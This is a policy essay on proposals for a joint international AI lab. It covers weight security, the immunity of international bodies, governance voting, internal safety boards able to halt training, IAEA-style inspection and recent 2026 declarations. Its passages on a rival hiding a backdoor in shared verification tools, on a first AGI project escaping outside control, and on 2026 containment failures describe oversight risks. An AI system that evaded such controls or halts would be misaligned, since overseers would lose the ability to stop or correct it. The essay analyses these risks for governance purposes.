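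### How well do companies keep their secrets?

A joint lab could leak and still be more secure than the companies. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop determined states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met level 3. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it, according to a Financial Times report based on two people familiar with the matter and relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

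Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not notice a skilled theft. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, and a hostile state could presumably assign more people to such an attack.

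Companies may protect their methods even less well than their weights. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers regularly move between rivals. Much knowledge has also spread openly. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research lab in China published deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models. Developers around the world adopted it.

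Governments could make model weights more secure. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle attacks by states on its own, and they want governments to share classified warnings and help vet staff. Belfield would put his proposed joint lab's computers in the United States, protected by US security agencies. He expects such a lab to be more secure than a company but less secure than a purely national project.

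Strict security would have serious drawbacks. Staff at the strictest security levels might have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, disclose their finances and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects these rules to slow research and put off recruits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that closing every route for espionage could take years and deprive a country of the foreign talent its leading companies depend on. Many secret facilities also screen people by citizenship, but a joint lab can't admit only one country's citizens.

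The damage from a leak also depends on how soon outsiders would have caught up anyway. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of these models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

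If the gap remains a matter of months, stealing one more lab's weights would gain a thief a few months at most. Europe's planned lab, which would trail the leaders and do open research, would have even less worth stealing. An exclusive lab's weights, however, might be years ahead of anything else because no lawful competitor could release similar models, and a single theft could undo the arrangement. Merging the leading projects would leave fewer targets for thieves but make the remaining one much more valuable. MAGIC's severe security rules therefore make sense, but they would be excessive for a lab that plans to publish its work.

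### Would a safety-only lab spread less?

A lab that trains no frontier models has none of its own that could be stolen, but it still needs models to study. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem in the AI Safety Project, their proposed international centre for safety research. Its researchers might copy a company's weights, clone a model through its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. Companies may refuse access for these reasons. A lab that studied models from several companies could also let a spy learn all their secrets in one place.

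Much of the work can be done without spreading the newest models' weights. Ho and colleagues expect researchers to develop safety tests and probe models for weaknesses through an interface, without seeing the weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model do, requires weights, but they may not have to be the newest model's. If downloadable models are only months behind, researchers can study those without spreading weights any further. They might miss a danger that first appears in the most capable systems, so a few people would still need closer access to those systems, perhaps on a company's own premises.

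Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when geopolitical rivals work together on AI safety. The research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or it may help a rival more than the leader. Partners may have to reveal other national secrets, since studying whether AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A partner may also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

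They consider four areas of research. Work on verification and protocols looks less difficult to share than work on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against sharing any of the four.

| Research area | A danger of sharing it | What might limit the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims, such as how much compute a training run used | A rival hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Developing the tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws |
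| Protocols: common safety rules and incident standards | States promote rules that favour their own companies | Writing down mainly what all sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computing clusters | A rival uses them to build harmful systems | Letting all partners see how the others use a shared cluster |
| Evaluations: tests of a model's abilities and safety | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Testing less sensitive traits, such as bias |

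The low ranking of evaluations is a problem for a safety-only lab, because testing is one of the tasks Ho and colleagues think it could do through an interface. Both papers can be right, because an interface protects the weights but doesn't stop a tester from learning how to get dangerous work out of a model, or from using the test as a target when training another one. Bucknall and colleagues also had rivals such as the United States and China in mind. Close allies can share more, and the British and American AI safety institutes have already tested models together.

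Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

AI safety research can't always be separated from research that makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models less likely to produce harmful answers. It also makes them better at following instructions, which helped turn them into products that people wanted to use. Ho and colleagues would publish the Project's safety findings for use worldwide, and let member states own or cheaply license its other commercially valuable inventions.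 Reinforcement learning from human feedback would belong in both groups. A safety-only lab would therefore need a review before publication much like MAGIC's, and if the reviewers held back everything that made models more useful, developers would not receive some of the best safety methods.

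## Who could oversee a joint lab and stop it?

Outsiders can catch an AI company's mistakes. Rivals build similar models, independent researchers test the company's models, customers can sue, and regulators can impose fines. A joint lab could lose most of these checks, depending on its design.

An exclusive lab such as MAGIC would have no rival, so if it announced that its newest model was safe, nobody else could build a similar one to check the claim. Secrecy would also shut out independent scientists, so the only outsiders with much access would be the governments that paid for the lab.

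If those governments had put billions into a lab and promised their voters a share of the benefits, they would have reasons to believe the more reassuring of two test results. Belfield models a joint lab on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help pay for. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield admits, but most of the partners have stayed in it.

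### CERN's immunity from the courts

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. CERN has had this immunity in Switzerland since 1955, and in 2004 its member states adopted a protocol that extends it to all their countries. Other international organisations have similar privileges (CERN Courier, 2004).

CERN says the immunity protects its independence from individual member states. This is a good reason, because if Swiss judges could give CERN orders, Switzerland would have more control over it than the other countries that fund it. In return, the protocol requires CERN to settle its disputes in other ways, such as arbitration.

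CERN's agreement with Switzerland protects it from every form of legal process unless it waives the protection. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, a Swiss court therefore refused to consider an appeal by a group of building firms that wanted to annul an arbitrators' decision about a construction contract. Under Scotland's *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland) Order 2009*, CERN's director-general also has a diplomat's immunity from lawsuits, which only CERN's governing Council can waive.

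Suppose a joint AI lab in Geneva had the same terms, and criminals used its model to shut down a hospital abroad. The hospital couldn't sue the lab in Switzerland without the lab's consent. Arbitration wouldn't help much, because it usually depends on a contract and the hospital wouldn't have one. The hospital would have to ask its own government to complain to the governments that own the lab. The lack of legal recourse matters less for CERN, whose experiments are unlikely to harm outsiders.

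Recent state AI laws might not cover a joint lab. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is unclear whether contributions from member states would count as revenue. If the United States joined the lab by treaty and granted it immunity, the treaty would also override state law.

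The EU's AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies, so it would be more likely to apply to a joint lab. But its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, and it exempts models made solely for scientific research or for military use. A lab that never released its models could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply. Even if the Act did apply, European officials might need the lab's permission to enter the building, since agreements like CERN's usually keep national authorities out.

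The founders could avoid much of this by granting less immunity. The Swiss court pointed out that an international organisation has immunity only because an agreement grants it. The fusion experiment ITER has broad privileges too, but its founding agreement obliges it to follow French rules on nuclear safety and licensing. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up the assembly of ITER's reactor, even though the project belongs to the EU, the United States, China, Russia and three other countries. A joint AI lab could accept a national regulator in the same way, though no country has a frontier AI regulator with comparable experience.

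### Would many governments check one another?

Sastry and colleagues warn that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain a monopoly on the technology. They add that there is no agreed way to govern such a lab, and they doubt that existing proposals are good enough. Belfield and Brundage, neither of whom opposes the idea of a joint lab, co-wrote the paper.

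Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western projects would probably be bad because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It recommends trying to make AGI development safer whether or not the projects merge, rather than campaigning for a merger.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI speeds up AI research enough, the first project to build AGI may get so far ahead that it decides what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. This is a problem for supporters of an exclusive lab, because the lead that would let the lab pause would also make it very hard to resist.

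Letting the lab do only the first and most expensive stage of training could limit its power. Private companies would then finish the models and compete to sell them. If someone could enforce these limits, the lab couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use its own AI for lobbying.

Supporters reply that a lab with many owners is harder to abuse than one owned by a single government or company. A president might secretly order a national lab to help rig an election or prepare a surprise attack. In a joint lab, the president would have to persuade several other governments to go along and keep the secret. Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from Congress and even the vice president. He ranks an allied lab above a national or private one for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility.

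This reply is strongest if the members have votes, but Belfield doubts that they would. He considers decisions by consensus, simple majority, and votes weighted by funding, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

The threat to leave could be effective early on, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all supply essential parts of the chip industry. It would be much weaker once the United States had the chips and a finished model.

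If members do vote, a deadlock could either prevent a training run or keep it going, depending on what the vote is for. MacAskill's coalition would have nine founders. If starting a large run required a two-thirds majority, six would have to agree, so any four could block it. But if the same majority were required to stop a run, any four who wanted to protect their investment could keep it going. Requiring the vote before a run starts is safer, although a lab that stayed deadlocked for years would give its members a reason to leave and its rivals time to catch up.

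The members could build such a rule into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. No state could then go ahead alone, but any state could block all the others, even for reasons unrelated to safety. Each state would also need enough information about a run to judge it, and some of that information would be secret.

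### Safety bodies inside the lab

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for a single project under US government control. Most of them would also suit a joint lab.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. AI companies had containment failures in 2026, and a joint lab training similar models would face the same problem, so a quick way to stop a run seems worth having.

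The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before training starts and before staff start using a new model. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The board would need a supermajority to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for much more advanced models in time, and so expects the project to need pauses.

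Two more teams would keep the board informed. An audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether those rules worked. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse gives this team no part in deciding how to respond, because people who want to continue the project tend to find reasons why the risk is low. In a 1983 report, the US National Research Council also recommended a clear distinction between assessing and managing risks, but it didn't recommend entirely separate staff because the two groups might communicate less.

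The separation reduces bias, but as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, nobody has a proven method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. One competent team might report 1% and another 20%, and the board would have little basis for choosing between them.

A joint lab would also have trouble giving the board real power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress make the board's decisions legally binding. A joint lab would have to do this through its treaty, but the member states could later change the treaty or appoint more compliant experts. Long fixed terms would help, as would letting scientific academies nominate board members.

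Even a very good board would not solve the problem of concentrated power, which Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately sets aside. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe, but a government could still use a safe model to dominate its neighbours.

### Separating the builder from the inspector

Belfield would pair the joint lab with a separate inspection body, the International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would set safety standards, monitor large data centres remotely, and eventually send inspectors to them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the proposal, it would also supervise how the lab shared its models.

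An inspector who worked for the joint lab would have a conflict of interest, because finding a serious fault would delay the project that pays their salary. The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission is a good precedent for separate oversight. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a new agency. A separate agency could also compare the joint lab with any companies that still trained frontier models, and report its findings to governments outside the lab.

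Belfield's agency would be less independent than this suggests. Like the IAEA, it would both promote and inspect the technology, which would partly recreate the conflict that Congress tried to remove. Many of the same governments would also presumably help run both the lab and the agency.

The agency's main penalty would be a ban on importing advanced AI chips. This could be devastating for a country that depends on imports, but the joint lab's computers would be in the United States, which leads the group that controls chip exports. The agency could punish the lab only if allies such as Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to cut off the United States. Inspectors might therefore be able to find problems at the lab but struggle to stop them.

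### Inspection without a lab

States could also set up inspections without a joint lab. Scher and colleagues drafted such an agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve each run in writing.

States would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could break the lower limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to break the higher limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

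Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the agreement would also restrict research. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved runs used only methods from a permitted list. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary.

They admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors would see all the code and data for each approved run, and even if they couldn't take files away, they could remember a clever method. But these leaks would probably do less harm than leaks from a joint lab, because the agreement would forbid frontier runs and the permitted methods would already be on a shared list. Visits to military data centres would be harder to accept.

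Deadlock is a problem here too, because the United States and China would each have a veto. This is safe for approving a training run, since the run doesn't happen if they disagree, but it makes tightening the limits harder. The agency's director could lower them in an emergency, but the old limits would return after 30 days unless both countries agreed to keep the change, however much algorithms had improved.

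Scher and colleagues don't permanently rule out a joint lab. One condition they suggest for lifting the ban is a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They would create the inspectors before the lab, which seems sensible because the staff and governments behind an existing lab have reasons to resist inspection. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

### What governments have agreed so far

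Governments have started to discuss inspection. In July 2026 all members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first meeting dedicated to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

In September a group of leaders went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They called for mandatory tests before companies release models, and for evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day. The United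 States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed.

On 9 November, nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They committed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help.

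Neither the September list nor the Paris Declaration creates an inspection agency, limits training, sets a penalty for breaking a promise or specifies who would oversee a joint lab. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to Scher and colleagues' plan, did not sign even these modest commitments.
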